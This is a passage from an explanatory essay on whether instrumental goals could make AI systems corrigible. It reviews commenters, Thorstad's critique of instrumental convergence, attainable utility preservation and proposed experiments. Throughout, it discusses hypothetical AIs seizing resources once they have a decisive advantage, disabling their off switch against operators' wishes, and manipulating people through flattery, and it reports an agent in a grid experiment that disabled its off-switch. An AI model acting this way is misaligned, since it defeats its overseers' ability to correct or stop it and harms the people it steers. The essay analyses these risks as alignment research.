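Another commenter, tailcalled, thought the argument was a very good reply to the fear that training will produce AIs with dangerous goals of their own, but said it "completely breaks down" for law enforcement and warfare, because an agent with adversaries has to protect every subgoal against them.

In the restaurant example, a chef tells her colleagues where the eggs are because it saves them time. If one of them is stealing eggs for a rival, she has a reason to hide them, keep her plans secret and buy more than she needs. Her goal is still instrumental, but it no longer gives her a reason to be open or sparing with resources.

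Another commenter doubted that adversaries were such a problem, since each side would still have reasons to avoid large side effects. In reply, tailcalled pointed to the world wars, the nuclear arms race and the strain an immune response puts on the body. Bombs destroy an enemy's buildings along with everything else nearby. An agent whose opponent is trying to drain its resources also has reasons to become less predictable, trust people less, win quickly and take more resources from elsewhere.

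Noosphere89 accepted that conflict removes the incentive for restraint, but thought the idea could still help with automated research on AI alignment. Such research faces much less opposition than policing or war, and people could use the results with more confidence if they trusted the AIs not to plant hidden flaws. According to tailcalled, AIs could already write plenty of text about alignment without taking over the world, and people could only learn how to make them handle human conflicts well by involving them in such conflicts.

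Noosphere89 then argued that most human conflicts wouldn't matter, because the AI would follow one person or a small group, whose instructions would determine how it treated everyone else. If Noosphere89 is right, the taxi driver again depends on the people in charge. But tailcalled doubted that the people developing AI have clear or coherent wishes about how it should treat everyone else.

### Restraint that pays and restraint that is built in

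Another commenter said the argument fails once any agent has a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to get its way against everyone else. Other agents' goals can then no longer constrain it.

This is true of an agent that holds back only because doing so benefits it. Suppose an AI would gain 10 by seizing a city's electricity and lose 100 if the city then retaliated. It will leave the electricity alone as long as it thinks the chance of retaliation is above 10 per cent. If the AI has a decisive advantage, that chance is close to zero, so it takes the electricity. Bostrom gave the same warning about a machine that promotes human welfare only to compute more digits of pi.

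But the chef in the original story holds back because of her terminal goal, not because she fears her colleagues. Even if she could take every egg in the building, doing so would work against that goal, because the other chefs couldn't cook and the restaurant would suffer. If the designers of an AI remove its terminal goal, they also remove this reason for restraint.

Designers could instead build the restraint in directly, so that the AI leaves common means available whether or not it gains anything by doing so. If built correctly, this restraint would hold even if the AI gained a decisive advantage. But a goal that an agent pursues for no further reason is a terminal goal, so the designers would have replaced one terminal goal with another.

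The shutdown problem then returns, because an AI with this goal may expect to look after the common means better than its replacement would, which gives it a reason to disable its off switch. People with many different goals want to be able to switch off machines, so the switch might be one of the means the AI protects. But the AI would have to weigh the switch against all the other means. It could disable the switch to keep a hospital's power on, for example, if it thought its operators were making a mistake.

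### How strong is instrumental convergence?

Everything so far has assumed that agents with different goals do need mostly the same means. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims about this:

- **Goal Realization:** some things would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.
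- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they would probably pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Showing that power is useful to an AI therefore isn't enough to show that the AI would disempower humanity to get it.

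Thorstad argues that the leading arguments don't establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. One of them is that imperfect training will give AIs bad goals. He accepts that this will happen to some degree, but doubts that the goals will be bad enough. He told GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence, because a model can recognise a terrible plan described to it and still adopt a bad one while working on a difficult task.

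He also examines a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. In a simplified example, an agent can shut down, or it can stay on and choose between two rooms. There are six ways to assign rewards of 3, 2 and 1 to these three outcomes. Shutting down is best in two of them and staying on is best in four. Turner and colleagues prove a much more general result, that keeping more options open is better for most ways of rearranging the rewards.

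Thorstad replies that the number of possible rewards is weak evidence of which ones an AI will learn. For example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Somebody could have the opposite values, but that doesn't mean he could easily have had them. He also imagines replacing the single "off" state with a huge network of harmless states, where the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. By the same counting argument, most agents would choose to count sheep. Either that is true and developers have an easy way to make AIs harmless, or the number of options is a poor guide to what agents will do.

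Wentworth and Lorell's argument depends on Goal Realization, not Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, because their agent has to know what would help other agents. Thorstad's examples support at least a modest version of Goal Realization. But the argument also requires the common means to cover most of what each agent needs. According to Thorstad, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow finds that a few constraints on what AIs might desire severely restrict the number of convergent goals. If there are few common means, a generally corrigible AI could leave people their money and electricity while destroying most of what people wanted to use these for.

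If convergence turns out to be weak, Wentworth and Lorell's AI would protect people less well, but there would also be less need for it. Other AIs would be less dangerous, because fewer of them would have a reason to seize everything. Gallow even argues that an agent that wants to keep its options open may have a reason not to disempower humans, because doing so would leave it with fewer agents to interact with.

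## Can the idea be made precise and tested?

The baker's reason to protect the eggs is obvious, but programmers don't yet know how to write that kind of implicit constraint into a machine. Wentworth and Lorell outline a possible approach in *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing*. They want to find an instrumental goal's "type signature", a programming term for the kind of object something is. A terminal goal can be a utility function, but an instrumental goal would also need constraints, and nobody has worked out their general form.

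Wentworth and Lorell suggest picking a class of optimisation problems and a way to split them into subproblems. A researcher would work through some examples, check that the subproblems have implicit constraints, and write the constraints out. After repeating this for other classes, the researcher would look for a form that recurs in the constraints. Finally, the researcher would argue that this form is the only right one, for instance by deriving it from a few simple requirements. Without that argument, the form might only be a convenient way to describe the chosen examples.

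### Constraints as prices

One commenter imagined being an AI in charge of so many robots that it couldn't plan all their movements together. It could simulate a market, with prices for iron ore, robot-hours and everything else. It would go through its decisions one at a time, look for changes that "make money", and update the prices. Some firms do this on a small scale, for example by assigning 0.1 per cent of a warehouse's upkeep to a sofa that takes up 4 of its 4,000 square metres. The AI could also price noise, heat and pollution, and add a price whenever it noticed a side effect it had missed.

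These are shadow prices, which measure how much the best achievable result would improve with one more unit of a scarce resource. Suppose a kitchen has 16 eggs and 10 hours of oven time, and can sell everything it bakes.

| Dish | Eggs | Oven-hours | Earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cake | 2 | 2 | $30 |
| Quiche | 4 | 1 | $30 |

The best plan is 4 cakes and 2 quiches, which uses everything and earns $180. To find the prices, let e be the price of an egg and h the price of an oven-hour. Each dish in the plan must use resources worth exactly what it earns, so

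2e + 2h = 30 and 4e + h = 30,

which gives e = 5 and h = 10. At these prices the kitchen's whole stock is worth 16 × 5 + 10 × 10 = $180, the same as the plan earns.

The baker can use the prices instead of a rule against breaking eggs. If a shortcut breaks one egg worth $5 but saves an hour of oven time worth $10, the baker should take it.

Now suppose a quiche earns $45. The best plan is still 4 cakes and 2 quiches, but an egg is now worth $10 and an oven-hour $5. The same shortcut costs $10 and gains $5, so the baker should refuse it.

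This supports part of what Wentworth and Lorell hope for. Eggs and oven time matter under both objectives, so an agent could know to be careful with them without knowing which objective it served. But it wouldn't know how careful to be with each. If it thought the two objectives equally likely, it could use the average price of $7.50 for both, but somebody would have to choose those probabilities. Even the list of things that matter can change. If a quiche earned only $12, the kitchen should bake 5 cakes and no quiches. It would then have 6 eggs left over, so an extra egg would be worth nothing.

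Harm to an outsider, such as the taxi driver, also has a price of zero unless the objective includes it. No dish needs his fares, so they don't affect the kitchen's prices, no matter how much a quiche earns. The designers could add his fares to the objective, but they would again have to specify whose interests count.

In reply to the market proposal, Wentworth and Lorell said that many top-level goals lead to similar ways of dividing up "property rights", and that a system could be generally corrigible by respecting these rights. This requires less than agreement on prices, since two agents might disagree about what an egg is worth and still agree that eggs and oven-hours are separate things that somebody can own. However, property rights also require deciding who owns each thing. A single planner can assign pretend ownership however it likes, but an AI and a stranger who both want the last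 egg may disagree about who owns it.

### When the prices don't exist

Another commenter sketched a proof that solving a resource problem is equivalent to finding market prices, provided that everyone wants at least as much of each good as they have and nobody's demand depends on what others own. The first condition is fairly easy to satisfy, since one can treat clean air, which people want more of, as the good instead of pollution, which they want less of.

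The second fails more often. The commenter imagined a rich person who wants a designer handbag only while it is exclusive, and a poorer person who wants one only while the rich person has it. Once the poorer person buys the bag, the rich person stops wanting it, and then the poorer person does too. That makes the bag exclusive again, so demand may never settle. Social networks can instead have more than one stable outcome. If people only want to be on whichever of two networks everyone else uses, there are two stable outcomes, each with its own prices, and the prices alone don't determine which network people should join.

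The standard theorem also needs a condition called convexity, which roughly means that people can divide goods and mix plans smoothly. The kitchen's prices are valid only if it can sell fractions of a dish. If it can only sell whole dishes, no single price per egg describes how its earnings change. Losing one of its 16 eggs cuts earnings from $180 to $150, while the 17th through 21st eggs add nothing. The 22nd egg then lets it bake 3 cakes and 4 quiches for $210.

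Even with fractions, the prices only hold for fairly small changes. If 10 eggs break, the remaining 6 are only enough for 3 cakes, so the kitchen loses $90, not the $50 implied by a price of $5 per egg. This is a serious problem for AI safety, where the worst harms are large and hard to reverse. An agent would have to recalculate the whole plan before doing anything drastic, and the prices were meant to make that unnecessary.

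Some prices may also be too hard to calculate. A third commenter gave the example of an AI's reputation among people who respond to it in complex and chaotic ways. The AI might do better to be overly cautious by default and think through each exception.

### Combining possible goals

Another commenter said MIRI had argued in earlier work that uncertainty about its goal doesn't make an AI corrigible, because an agent that maximises an average over possible goals still has something fixed to maximise. The commenter suggested keeping the uncertainty but multiplying a plan's scores on the possible goals instead of averaging them. For example, suppose one plan scores 10 on the first possible goal and 0 on the second, while another scores 4 on both. Adding the scores favours the first plan by 10 to 8, but multiplying them favours the second by 16 to 0.

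An agent that multiplies its scores on the possible goals would be much more reluctant to ruin any one of them. But if one goal scores zero whatever the agent does, every plan ties at zero. Wentworth and Lorell replied that uncertainty is part of their idea but not central to it.

### A world that comes in parts

Daniel C, another commenter, asked what the world must be like for subgoals to make sense. A baker can go out for cocoa and ignore almost everything else only because the world is modular, in the sense that most things don't affect the errand. But if nothing the baker did could change which things affect which, there would be no need to protect this modularity. Daniel C concluded that the world must be modular in a way that actions can break.

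Daniel C calls an object's position a second-order variable because it determines how other variables influence one another. Most objects directly affect only the objects near them, so moving an object changes what it affects. On this view, respecting someone else's subgoal means preserving second-order variables, such as the places and condition of the kitchen equipment. This explains why a chef should put the eggs back where the others expect them, even if she hasn't used any. Daniel C suggested building AIs that explicitly represent such variables in their picture of the world.

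In the kitchen with 16 eggs, keeping every tool in its proper place isn't enough, because the cake-baker can still use up the eggs that the quiche-baker needs. Both bakers could learn from prices that eggs are scarce, but prices still wouldn't fully separate their jobs. At $5 an egg and $10 an oven-hour, a cake uses $30 of resources and earns $30, so a baker who knew only the prices would have no reason to bake 4 cakes rather than 40, and somebody would still have to coordinate the quantities.

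Algon had informally tested a similar idea, which he credited to tailcalled. The idea was that if plans naturally divide into parts whose effects don't leak into the rest of the world, that division might give a natural measure of impact. Algon repeatedly split his own instrumental goals into smaller ones and asked whether the pieces seemed like natural abstractions, meaning concepts that many different minds would arrive at. They didn't, and he became more pessimistic. But while writing his comment, he decided that his examples weren't much evidence and that the idea might be more likely to work than he had thought.

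### Attainable utility preservation

Garrett Baker pointed out that the proposal sounds a lot like attainable utility preservation (AUP), and suspected that its inventor, Alexander Turner, had already worked out much of the mathematics. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give an agent its normal task and a set of auxiliary goals, then penalise any action that changes how well it could achieve the auxiliary goals. For an action a in a situation s, the penalty is

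PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|, summed over the auxiliary goals.

Here Qᵢ(s, a) is the total future reward the agent could expect on auxiliary goal i if it took action a and then pursued that goal as well as possible, with later rewards counting for less. The symbol ∅ means doing nothing for one step. The agent's reward for its real task, R, then becomes

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s).

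SCALE is usually the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅), and the designer chooses λ to set how cautious the agent should be.

Suppose the baker's auxiliary goals are an omelette and a custard, each with an attainable value of 10 if the baker does nothing. A rushed cocoa trip cuts both to 5, so the penalty is 10 and the scale is 20. With λ at 0.67, the paper's default, a task reward of 0.99 for rushing falls to about 0.66, so a careful trip with a reward of 0.90 and no penalty now scores higher.

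Turner and colleagues tested the method in small grid puzzles. The agent had to do its task without side effects such as pushing a crate irreversibly into a corner or bumping into a person. Nobody told it to avoid these side effects, but as few as five random auxiliary goals could be enough to make it do so. This is the nearest thing to experimental support for Wentworth and Lorell's hope that an agent can protect a goal it doesn't know by protecting what many other goals need. But the puzzles contain few objects, so five random goals can cover what matters there much more easily than they could in a city.

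AUP also differs from their proposal. It keeps a main task for the agent. It measures what the agent itself could achieve, which may be quite different from what other people could achieve, and it penalises gains in this ability as well as losses. A chef who clears a counter can cook more dishes afterwards, so AUP penalises her for it, while Wentworth and Lorell want her to clear it for her colleagues.

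Turner and colleagues had a good reason to penalise gains. An agent that expects people to shut it down can keep its abilities by hiding, and a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage this. The simplest version of their agent still disabled its off-switch. Its penalty formula compares an action with a single idle step, after which the agent could still disable the switch, so waiting barely seemed to reduce its abilities. They suggest comparing the predicted results of several idle steps.

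Harms's worry about brittle or crippling constraints also applies here. Side effects return if λ is too low, and if it is above 1, the agent never finishes a task that ends the episode. Ending the episode makes every auxiliary goal unattainable, so the penalty equals the scale and a reward of 1 for finishing becomes 1 − λ, which is negative.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) identifies further limits of the original method, which requires the agent to work out the best way to pursue every auxiliary goal, offers no principled way to choose λ, and doesn't guarantee how often violations will occur. The paper replaces the auxiliary values with scores of any kind and adjusts λ as the agent runs. This guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of bad outcomes, which would be useful for small, frequent mistakes, but a low average rate is less reassuring if one of the bad outcomes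 could be a catastrophe.

### Advice and manipulation

Byrnes objects that limiting an AI's impact can't separate good advice from manipulation. Suppose a woman plans to spend her savings on a boat. One AI truthfully tells her that the hull is rotten, so she keeps the money. Another flatters her into putting the money in a fund that pays the AI's developer. Both AIs have changed her plans, and both changes may greatly affect her life, so a penalty for such changes would discourage the honest warning as well as the flattery.

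The distinction between terminal and instrumental goals offers a partial answer, since an AI could perhaps correct people's subgoals freely but leave their terminal goals untouched. The warning changes the woman's subgoal of buying this boat, but not her wish to sail. Byrnes's broader argument makes this difficult, because he thinks people's goals are underdetermined and change with circumstances. One of his commenters added that people confuse what they want for its own sake with what they want as a means. If the woman doesn't know whether she wants to sail or to impress her brother, there may be no fixed goal behind the purchase for the AI to leave alone.

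Wentworth and Lorell could also appeal to openness. Accurate beliefs help with almost any goal, so an agent that protects means common to many goals has a reason not to lie. This would rule out telling someone that a sound hull is rotten, but an AI can also steer people by choosing which true things to mention.

Shadow prices don't help, because they take people's wishes as given. An AI could raise the value of a quiche from $30 to $45 by persuading customers to like quiche more. The kitchen could use the new prices to work out how to serve the new tastes, but not to judge whether the AI should have changed those tastes. AUP has a similar gap if designers apply it to people's abilities. If an AI talked someone out of painting, that person could still paint as well as before, so the measure would show no loss. Byrnes thinks AUP rests on the same confused picture of free will as the everyday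 idea of manipulation.

Byrnes considers other ways to draw the line. Harms had suggested, as a stopgap, penalising an AI for moving people's values away from what those values would be if the AI did nothing. Byrnes replies that even true facts can shift people's values in this way, though he later conceded that he might have overstated this. Another approach counts an influence as good advice if it moves a person towards what they would conclude after unlimited time to reflect. Byrnes thinks this is worth considering, but doesn't know how to train an AI to want it.

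A commenter argued that some cases are still clear because people can consent to influence, as they do in therapy or life coaching. Another replied that some people who consent to coaching later feel that the coach manipulated them. Consent probably helps with ordinary cases, but it helps less with an AI that can predict which requests people will agree to and influence them before it asks.

### The proposed experiment

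Wentworth and Lorell also suggest an experiment based on the restaurant example. Researchers would train a system to work with many copies of itself, or with other systems, on shared top-level goals in a fairly general environment, and then "see what happens". Wentworth and Lorell don't say what result would confirm the idea.

Cooperation among the copies wouldn't be enough evidence, because Harms would expect that from any agents that share a goal. A better test would place the trained system among unfamiliar agents with different goals. Researchers could compare it with a second system trained the same way, except that each copy was rewarded only for its own task. If the first system left more resources for the unfamiliar agents and kept them better informed, that would be evidence that it had learned something like general corrigibility.

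Some trials should let the system take everything without risk of retaliation, so that good behaviour brings it no benefit. Others should include needs that did not appear in its training, such as the violinist's need for one particular violin. To test for corrigibility in the stricter sense, a person should order the system to stop in a case where the system has good evidence that the person is mistaken. If it stops only when it agrees, it is behaving like the baker who knows that the tin contains gravy powder.

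Even good results would leave some doubt about what the system had learned, since it might value cooperation for its own sake or just have picked up habits that earned reward. One way to check is to make a subgoal useless and see whether the system still pursues it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) ran a similar test on an agent in a grid. When a locked door blocked its way, the agent always fetched the key and reached its goal. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs. In another layout, with two paths, it picked up the key 67.3 per cent of the time, which the paper treats as a bias towards the path with the key.

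The agent picks up a key automatically when it enters the right square, so some of these pickups may have been accidental. The bias still suggests that something that is usually a means can attract an agent even when getting it achieves nothing. Nobody trained the agent among copies of itself or measured how it treated others, so the experiment doesn't test Wentworth and Lorell's thesis. But it shows why researchers shouldn't assume that a system treats something only as a means just because it is only a means in the task.

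Nobody seems to have published a test of the thesis itself in 2025 or 2026, although someone may have run a relevant experiment under another name. Related proposals also have little evidence behind them. In his October 2025 interview with Wiblin, Harms said that essentially no empirical work had followed his proposal to make corrigibility an AI's only goal. *Corrigibility Transformation* reports corrigible behaviour in grid puzzles and in language models given the method as a prompt. In this method, the agent predicts how much reward it would get if it could prevent updates without penalty, then pursues that predicted reward one step at a time, so it gains nothing from actually preventing an update. This is evidence that designers can add corrigibility to a goal, at least in simple settings, but it doesn't show that instrumental goals already have it.
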